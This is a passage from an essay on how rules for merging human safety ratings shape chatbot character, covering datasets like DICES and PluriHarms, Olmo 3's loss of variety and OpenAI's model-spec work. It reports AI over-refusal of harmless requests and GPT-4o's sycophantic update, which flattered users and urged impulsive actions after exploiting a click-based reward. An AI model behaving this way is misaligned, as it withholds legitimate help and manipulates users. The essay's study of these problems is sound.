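| Eight flags from 100 raters | 13% | 79% |

Adding raters to a one-flag veto catches more harm but also rejects more harmless replies. The large panel in the last row catches more harm and rejects fewer harmless replies than a one-flag veto with five raters, because it can distinguish a reply that 5% of people flag from one that 10% flag. The proportional veto core, which gives each group vetoes in proportion to its size, also relies on shares of raters instead of single objections. But few developers would pay 100 people to rate every reply.

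Harmful replies are usually rarer than harmless ones. If 2% of replies contain a harm that one person in ten can see, a rule that rejects any reply flagged by at least one of five raters will reject about 27 harmless replies for every harmful one it catches.

In practice, raters' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one harmless reply in ten is dry or blunt, and raters wrongly flag those replies 41% of the time and all others 1% of the time. The average false-flag rate is still 5%. A one-flag veto with five raters now rejects only 14% of harmless replies, including 93% of the dry or blunt ones. Even a majority rule would reject a third of the dry or blunt replies. The effect on a model's character therefore depends heavily on whether raters wrongly flag the same kinds of reply.

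### Harms that a majority overlooks

Testing these rules on real ratings requires many raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller set, 123 Americans each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers then dropped 19 of these raters for careless work.

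In-house safety experts also labeled the same replies. They disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the experts called the reply unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did. This suggests that majorities miss much of what experts count as harm. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so some of the gap may reflect a stricter company policy.

DICES also builds a veto into each rater's verdict, because a "yes" to any of 16 questions about possible harms made the overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" 1% of the time on each question would rate 15% of harmless replies unsafe. One question asked whether the reply engaged with or played down a controversial topic, so a candid opinion could count as unsafe. About a third of all verdicts were "unsafe". With 104 raters, a rule rejecting any reply that a single rater flagged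 would probably have rejected nearly all of them, although the experts rated more than 40% of the conversations benign.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used DICES to study why raters disagree. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicts which replies that person will call unsafe. Each rule combines features of the conversation, such as a false claim by the user and a change of subject by the chatbot. A reply counts as safe unless it matches a rule. To check the method, they had GPT-4o label data twice, once told to treat weapons as safe and once told to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules correctly showed the difference between the two sets of labels.

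They then compared rules fitted to each demographic group's majority labels with rules fitted to the overall majority's labels. Most groups had distinct rules that picked out replies the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A model trained on the overall majority's labels would not learn about these objections.

Oesterling and colleagues give fairly mild examples of differences between groups. In one, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to what looked like advice to drink tea for a cough, and raters with less education did not. A majority that accepts these replies may be tolerating debatable answers rather than overlooking a danger.

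The number of harms that only one group sees also depends on how much certainty is required. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimates how often just one of several cultural groups would judge an item unsafe. In the larger DICES set, the share was 13% of conversations under the loosest certainty requirement, 4% under an intermediate one and zero under the strictest.

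Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules. Since each rule can only make the verdict stricter, this would in effect give every such group a veto. It would not help a group that accepts content the majority flags, such as a minority that may well enjoy humour most people find offensive.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared ways of merging safety labels from demographically diverse raters. They found that the labels contradict one another and that existing methods do not remove the contradictions. Merging also erased differences between people who belong to several groups at once, such as young Black women. Giving each broad demographic group a veto could therefore still miss objections from people in these overlapping groups.

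### Raters also flag evasive replies

In the first coffee-shop example, nobody flagged the hedged summary, so it survived the veto. Real raters are less predictable. Oesterling and colleagues compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels and found three recurring reasons for extra flags:

- Some raters flagged a reply because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. They had misunderstood the task.
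- Some flagged replies that changed the subject, apparently because they wanted the chatbot to refuse outright or correct the user.
- Some flagged follow-up questions, which could invite more talk about a harmful topic.

The experts called the replies in all three examples safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat only the first pattern as a mistake. They attribute the other two to guidelines that did not make clear whether changing the subject was good enough.

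Vetoes may not always favour blandness. Many chatbot replies in DICES were friendly and non-committal, and some raters flagged them for that reason. On provocative prompts, a one-flag veto may therefore favour plain refusals and firm corrections over vague friendliness. But if raters follow the first pattern and flag whatever comes after a hostile message, the veto can reject any reply, and the flags give little indication of what the chatbot should have written.

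### Training a classifier on majority labels

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech. The annotators disagreed on about half the posts. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was offensive or hate speech.

Those posts matter less for a harm flag, since all three raters saw some harm in them. With three raters, a one-flag veto and a majority vote differ when exactly one rater objects. That happened in 278 (36%) of the 782 test posts that the majority called normal, and the veto would reject all of these. If raters objected only by mistake, each independently 5% of the time, the figure would be about 14%. HateXplain was built to study hate speech, so ordinary chatbot replies would presumably draw fewer objections.

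*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* then compares three classifiers built on BERT, a small language model. The first was trained on majority labels and the second on soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to get its final prediction.

| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong at the boundary |
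|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The last column covers only posts that split raters between offensive and hateful. On these posts, keeping more information about disagreement lowered the classifiers' confidence in their wrong answers but did not improve their accuracy. Part of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable if a two-to-one vote decided which answer counts as correct. Averaging the separate outputs also merges the raters' judgments again at the last step, which may hide minority views the classifier had learned.

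The lower confidence could still be useful, because a developer who filters replies with such a classifier could send uncertain cases to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. This would work less well with the classifier trained on majority labels, which was often confident when it was wrong.

Raters in HateXplain also marked the words that justified their labels, which helps to check whether their disagreement was just carelessness. When one rater chose "offensive" and another chose "hateful", the words they marked overlapped by at least half in 58% of pairs, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. These raters seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places, so a better explanation of the task might not resolve their disagreement.

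### Unstable harm judgments

A minority objection deserves less weight if the same person might not repeat it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. An AI model wrote the prompts at graded levels of harm, and raters disagreed most in the middle and upper range. The researchers' examples of borderline cases include edgy humour, political controversy and sensitive personal experiences.

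Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings. Li and colleagues consider even the small effects systematic, but giving each demographic group a veto would leave most disagreement unresolved.

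Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a real preference. They looked for pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms data that made the same request in different words. On these pairs, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for this pair fell from 80 to 65.

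Hedged replies get unstable ratings too. In PRISM, one person rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the time.

Raters with above-median inconsistency were also more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the others. Removing them therefore raises the average harm rating and tends to move majority labels from "harmless" to "harmful".

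The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests that 11% is a better estimate. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, using 50 as the threshold. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from inconsistent raters flipped 11. The 18.6% figure matches the sum of these two counts, but only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

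Removing inconsistent raters can make majority labels stricter, but it can make labels under a one-flag veto more lenient, because it can remove flags but not add any. If the developer replaced those raters with consistent ones, the veto would probably become stricter too.

It is unclear whether the stricter labels are better. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, warns that removing raters who diverge from the rest can raise agreement while silencing minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much the same person's ratings vary across random sets of prompts.

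However, this measure can penalise careful judgment. In one pair of prompts, the average harm rating was 28 for a question about how a school records and shares grades, and 51 for one about what personal details it holds. A rater who distinguishes sharply between such requests will look less consistent than one who gives every question about privacy the same high score. Some of the "consistent" raters may therefore be judging by topic, and training on their labels could teach a model to refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics.

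### What caution costs

Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one is a common form of over-refusal. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) reports a chat model's refusal rates before and after DPO on 465 pairs of replies. The rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on 1,319 harmless prompts that looked unsafe, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on 655 toxic prompts.

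Their labels came from a language model and fixed rules, with no vote among raters. The language model recorded facts about each prompt and reply, such as the topic, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the reply was a refusal. Eight written rules turned these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
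4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

This ranking penalises needless refusals, but a harm flag alone does not. If raters can only mark harm, a refusal to explain how vaccines work may pass as easily as a good explanation.

Lyu and Rahmani also trained the model on the same pairs with slightly different labels. In their main method, the language model interpreted each prompt once and used that interpretation for every reply. In the other version, it interpreted the prompt again for each reply. The model trained with the main method refused harmless prompts less often, by 3 percentage points, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The way developers construct safety labels can therefore change over-refusal, but this difference was small compared with the 40.8% over-refusal rate that remained. With so few training pairs, the experiment can't show how large the effect would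 be in a full training run.

Caution can also keep a model from giving information it has learned. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Models trained as assistants refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects such as gay rights and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of benign questions.

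The researchers estimated what a model might have answered by comparing the probabilities it gave to the available answers at the point where its refusal began. They scored both these withheld answers and freely given ones by how close they came to the average survey response, with 1 as a perfect match. On sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 and freely given answers 0.690. Withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had gone through alignment training. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with refusal, a model gave the withheld answer.

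Refusal therefore seems to block some knowledge without erasing it. The evidence that withheld answers are better is weaker, because there were only 29 sensitive questions and the difference in average scores disappeared on a broader set of 222. Some of the difference may also come from which questions the models refused. They often refused questions about gay rights, which they answered fairly accurately when they did answer, and readily answered questions about gender equality, which they answered badly.

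The refusal counts, which came from an AI judge, also needed correcting. Three people checked 500 of the replies it had labeled refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer. The researchers tested an automatic screen against these human judgments, and it flagged 36.5% of all supposed refusals as probable errors. Reclassifying those replies reduced the gap in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions, averaged over all 26 models, from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. Most of the correction came from two wordy models, including FANAR-1.9B, whose gap fell from 20.5 points to 1.9.

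Many of the misjudged replies began with a disclaimer and then answered. A model might say that it had no data and then estimate a 3, or decline to give opinions and then offer one as a hypothetical. This habit may matter as much to a model's character as refusal does, but a simple count of refusals does not capture it, because such a reply is neither a refusal nor a direct answer.

Caution can also have causes other than harm flags. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% after training on example replies to 19% after DPO and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The final stage used rewards that a computer can check, such as whether an answer is correct, so disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain the largest rise. GPT-5, by contrast, gave the most accurate answers to sensitive questions and refused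 them hardly more often than benign ones, so safety training does not necessarily lead to high refusal rates.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared a chat model trained on one-flag labels, which mark a text as harmful if any annotator flags it, with the same model trained on majority labels. *LionGuard* (2024) made a similar comparison for a moderation classifier, which detects unsafe text but does not write replies. Three language models labelled each text, and the developers considered requiring either two flags or all three to call it unsafe. They chose to require all three because the resulting labels were more accurate. A single labeller could therefore prevent a text from being called unsafe, whereas under a one-flag rule it could cause that label on its own.

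The link from vetoes to a bland character is therefore an inference. A one-flag veto clearly rejects more replies than a majority vote does. Many of the extra rejections would plausibly be jokes and blunt remarks, because people disagree most about borderline content, but no study here measured this. The least certain step is whether training on these rejections would make a model duller in everyday conversation. It might learn only to refuse certain dangerous requests and keep its sense of humour elsewhere. Trait hitchhiking could spread the caution further, while automated judges that penalise refusals could reduce it. The same uncertainty applies to rewards based on a low percentile of raters' scores.

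DICES would be a useful starting point for a direct test because it has many ratings per conversation, so researchers could create one-flag, 10% and majority labels from the same raters. They would need more conversations, though, and at least two replies to each prompt for DPO. They would also need to include ordinary requests, such as the one about the coffee shop, because a model's answers to hostile prompts are weak evidence of whether it can still tell a joke.

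## What released models show

Companies rarely publish how they merge their raters' judgments, so researchers have to infer the method from the finished model's behaviour. This is hard because different causes can produce the same habit. A model may hedge because its raters split into three camps that all had hedging as their second choice, because its developers rejected every flagged reply, because raters were told to reward humility, or because it was trained on text from another model that hedged. Some disclosures narrow the possibilities. The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data and a copy of the model after each training stage, and OpenAI has explained how changes to its rewards gave its models unwanted habits.

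### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

If aggregation rules cause most of the sameness in chatbots, replies should become more alike mainly when developers train on preferences. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of Olmo 3's training at which this happened. They had 13 versions of the model, each with 7 billion parameters, write 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to short stories. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the 16 embeddings were on average. They compared this average with the base model's, which had only learned to continue text.

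The versions belong to three lines of training. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds are trained first on example replies, then on preference pairs through DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much variety each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

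| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies | −62 | −38 | Skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | Skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and this stage accounts for the Think line's entire net loss. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after that stage, but its own 2.2 million examples come from more sources, including three OpenAI models. Training on them restored some variety, leaving the Instruct line 38% below the base model before DPO. DPO then removed another 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed so little from the Think models because they had little variety left.

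Olmo 3's developers used models rather than a vote among raters to choose the preferred replies for DPO, the stage where such a vote could have mattered. The Think pairs came from Delta Learning, which treats a stronger model's reply as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model. The last stage mainly used rewards that a computer can check. Olmo 3 therefore lost about two thirds of its variety even though its developers did not merge conflicting human ratings at any of these stages.

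The study shows that a developer can get a uniform model without its own rule for merging ratings, but human ratings may still have affected Olmo 3 indirectly. The OpenAI models that supplied examples and judgments had learned from human feedback, so Olmo 3 could have picked up habits from their text that OpenAI's merging rules had produced.

On PRISM's mostly controversial prompts, the final Think model gave replies that were 78% less varied than the base model's. On story prompts, variety fell 63% in both the Think and Instruct lines. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, and 16 from either trained model to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The wording became more varied even as the content became more alike, so a reader who saw only a few replies might not notice the similarity.

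Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct replies. Less than 10% remained for one set of programming problems, and 83% remained for a test of following precise instructions. The same comparison can't be made for jokes or opinions, because there is no way to check which ones are correct.

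RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, partly because it improved less. It solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model, and its stories were no better than the base model's. It kept this variety even though its training had no penalty to hold it near its starting point. When that penalty is weak or absent, any difference in reward can push a model to an extreme, but rewards for correct answers give little advantage to one style of story over another.

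The study can't show which perspectives disappeared. The final Think model's replies to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another fairly often, and the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or plain inconsistency. They also did not measure tone, so a model could score well for variety by covering many subjects in the same earnest voice.

### How alike different models are

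In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues argued that models from different companies give much the same answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the replies formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors. The paper also labels 2,150 of the original paper's replies, from 43 models, and finds a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The models therefore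 had one dominant answer and many less common ones, rather than two main answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second criticism is of the similarity measure. Jiang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They treated a value above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with the similarity of replies to different prompts, typically about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score above that baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

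| Pairs of replies | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, any ideas (original paper) | 61% |
| Same prompt, different ideas, grouped by embedding | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas, labelled by a language model | 20% |

A real but smaller effect remains. Pairs in the original paper passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The newer models were no more varied by the original measure. Replies from a single model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the 2025 result. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the famous example overstates the general pattern.

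Neither paper compares the models with people. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and a crowd of human writers might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without that comparison, the models' use of the river metaphor may show only that they learned a popular human idea, which could happen without a vote among raters. Even if people turn out to be more varied, the models could have converged through shared training text, imitation of one another, or similar preference data.

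Ratings can only encourage answers that a model still produces, so for qualities that only a minority of annotators value, the rare answers matter as much as the common one. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over the topics. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good. Many of the rarest metaphors came from five models that tended to answer with a list of options. Among replies that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85%.

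### Users' approval and testers' doubts

The link between feedback and character is clearer in cases where a company changed a reward and its model's manner then changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

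OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The weights on those signals are also an aggregation rule, and a small change in them can reverse a trait. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. The candid reply leads by 0.12 if clicks get 30% of the total weight, but trails by 0.12 if they get 45%. If the two replies start out equally likely and the penalty β is 0.1, this change in weight reduces the share of candid replies from 77% to 23%.

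Clicks also come from different people than ordinary ratings do. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the reply. If he is right, raters need not disagree about any reply. Each may reward agreement with their own opinions, and the model learns to agree with everyone. A majority vote, an average and a proportional mix would all preserve a preference that every rater shares, so changing the merging rule would not solve the problem.

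OpenAI had conflicting feedback on whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to a new version with other users' reactions to the existing one, seemed to like it, and automated tests of its behaviour looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

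OpenAI then changed how it reviews launches. It said that problems with personality, deception, hallucination or reliability could now block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. Testers' doubts can therefore work somewhat like a veto on a launch. Unlike a veto on individual replies, this leaves the previous model in place and doesn't teach the next one to avoid whatever someone flagged. It could still favour familiar manners if testers object to anything unusual.

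The episode is evidence against the idea that popular feedback always makes a model bland, since the update had a strong character and the users who tested it approved. The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because OpenAI also changed several other things, including how the model used memory and newer data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not release a version of the model with only that feedback removed.

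### A personality that spread

A developer can serve minority tastes by offering optional personalities and leaving the default unchanged. ChatGPT offered one called "Nerdy" until March 2026, and it was the source of the goblin mentions that later appeared in other conversations. Based on OpenAI's figures for Nerdy's share of replies and of goblin mentions, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did. The setting therefore kept the two styles far apart in how often they mentioned goblins, even though mentions grew at nearly the same rate in both.

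OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, when it found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1. The habit continued in GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but used "goblin" and similar words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and many of the model's example replies already mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics too.

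To fix this, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures, filtered out training data that contained creature words, and added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. The filter could remove apt jokes along with the tics. OpenAI also retired the Nerdy personality, which some users had chosen. Personalities that users select separately may share all their weights with the default, so rewarding one group's taste can change the model for everyone, and fixing that can take away something the group liked. Using separate models or small sets of added weights for each personality should reduce this problem, provided that developers don't train one personality on another's replies.

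Training a model to play distinct characters can also make its personas match fewer real people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas, had each persona fill in a standard personality questionnaire, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people. Coverage, roughly the share of real people whose answers closely resembled those of at least one persona, was 47% for a Llama model and 16% for a version with extra training on literary characters. For a larger Qwen model, it was 64% before further training for role-play and 38% after.

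The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. Personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than 6 standard deviations on average, when a difference of 2 would count as huge among people. A developer who trains a "dry" personality may get an exaggerated version of it. The narrowing did not occur on every task, since both role-play models gave a wider range of answers than their starting models on moral questions. These results are a caution about separate personalities rather than a direct test of them, because playing a survey respondent is different from answering a user's question in a certain manner.

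### Learning each person's preferences

A more ambitious alternative is to learn what each user wants. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that merged ratings train a model for an average user who may not exist, and that the model's replies therefore satisfy each user only partly. Personalization would give people with unusual tastes better replies without making anyone else's worse.

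The diagnosis combines two different outcomes, a compromise between the groups and the larger group's favourite. The coffee-shop examples produced both. Gârbacea also gives an example in which 60% of raters want direct replies and 40% want careful caveats, and says that training will favour directness, which would suit the majority very well. The case for personalization doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, because the 40% don't get the replies they want in either case.

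She answers several objections. Users may seem satisfied already, but they have never tried a model that fits them better. A separate model for each person sounds too expensive, but developers can store each person's preferences in a small set of added weights, and one existing system serves thousands of these from a single graphics processor. To those who worry that nobody could audit billions of different assistants, she proposes what she calls bounded personalization, with three levels:

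- Developers can freely adapt tone, length, format and technical level.
- They need safeguards before adapting to a user's values or emotional state.
- They should keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

Humour, bluntness and brevity mostly fall into the first group. Her evidence that personalization works is weaker. She reports gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark that includes tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style, but imitating how someone writes is different from answering in a way that person likes to read. She also cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She blames aggregated training, but as she describes the study, other factors such as safety training could also explain the result.

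Deciding what counts as a person's preference is harder. Someone may ask for blunt criticism in general and then click thumbs-down when they get it. A model that learns from the clicks will become agreeable to that user, much as GPT-4o became agreeable to everyone. OpenAI noted that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. A preference for bluntness seems more likely to be lost this way than a preference for brevity, since few people feel hurt by a short answer. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization can manipulate people or lock in their current values, and she wants users to be able to inspect and correct what a model has inferred about them. For bluntness, what a user asks for in advance is probably a better guide than their reaction to a single reply.

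Personalized models also need a default, because new users have no history and many people never change a setting. Developers still need some rule for merging annotators' ratings to set that default.

### Disputes settled in writing

Developers can settle some disputes before anyone rates a reply by writing down how the model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI designs rewards, it considers agreement with the Spec among other things. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so the failure also shows that a written rule has little effect if no reward or test enforces it. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues,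 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them.

A written specification can settle a dispute directly, for example by ruling out flattery, or it can decide whose wishes count. In OpenAI's chain of command, the company sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits set by both. Users can override many defaults, so anyone who wants dry humour can ask for it even if most raters preferred replies without it. This helps only people who know what to ask for, and only if the model can still write a dry reply.

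OpenAI has also asked the public what the defaults should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable. They explained their choices and wrote their own criteria. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and on average people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

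The researchers proposed changes to the Spec to address some of these gaps. In one method, they used a model to look for patterns of disagreement between the public and the Spec, suggest new wording, and keep the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also weighed risks that could not be seen in the rankings, such as large-scale political manipulation.

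This process handled disagreement between the public and OpenAI more fully than disagreement within the public. The researchers concentrated on preferences that participants shared, which resembles a consensus filter applied to principles instead of individual replies. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone on some matters, left those for future research, and suggested that it might one day offer several defaults. The 80% figure doesn't show whether everyone disagreed with the Spec occasionally or the same people disagreed with it most of the time. The model that applied the Spec had previously been trained on human preferences, which may have raised its agreement with the participants. OpenAI published the responses, so other researchers can examine the splits among participants.

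The latest revision leaves more to the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of a user's preferences.

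Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that some of the deleted material was about character rather than style. The earlier version had sections on loving humanity and being curious, and he would have given them more weight instead of removing them. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

With fewer written rules about manner, models could accommodate unusual tastes better if they read each user well, but whatever the reward signals favour could also have more influence. OpenAI has not published how it weights those signals or merges the ratings behind them. If ChatGPT became noticeably drier or blander after the update, an outsider could not tell whether the new text, a different pool of raters or a new way of merging their ratings caused the change.
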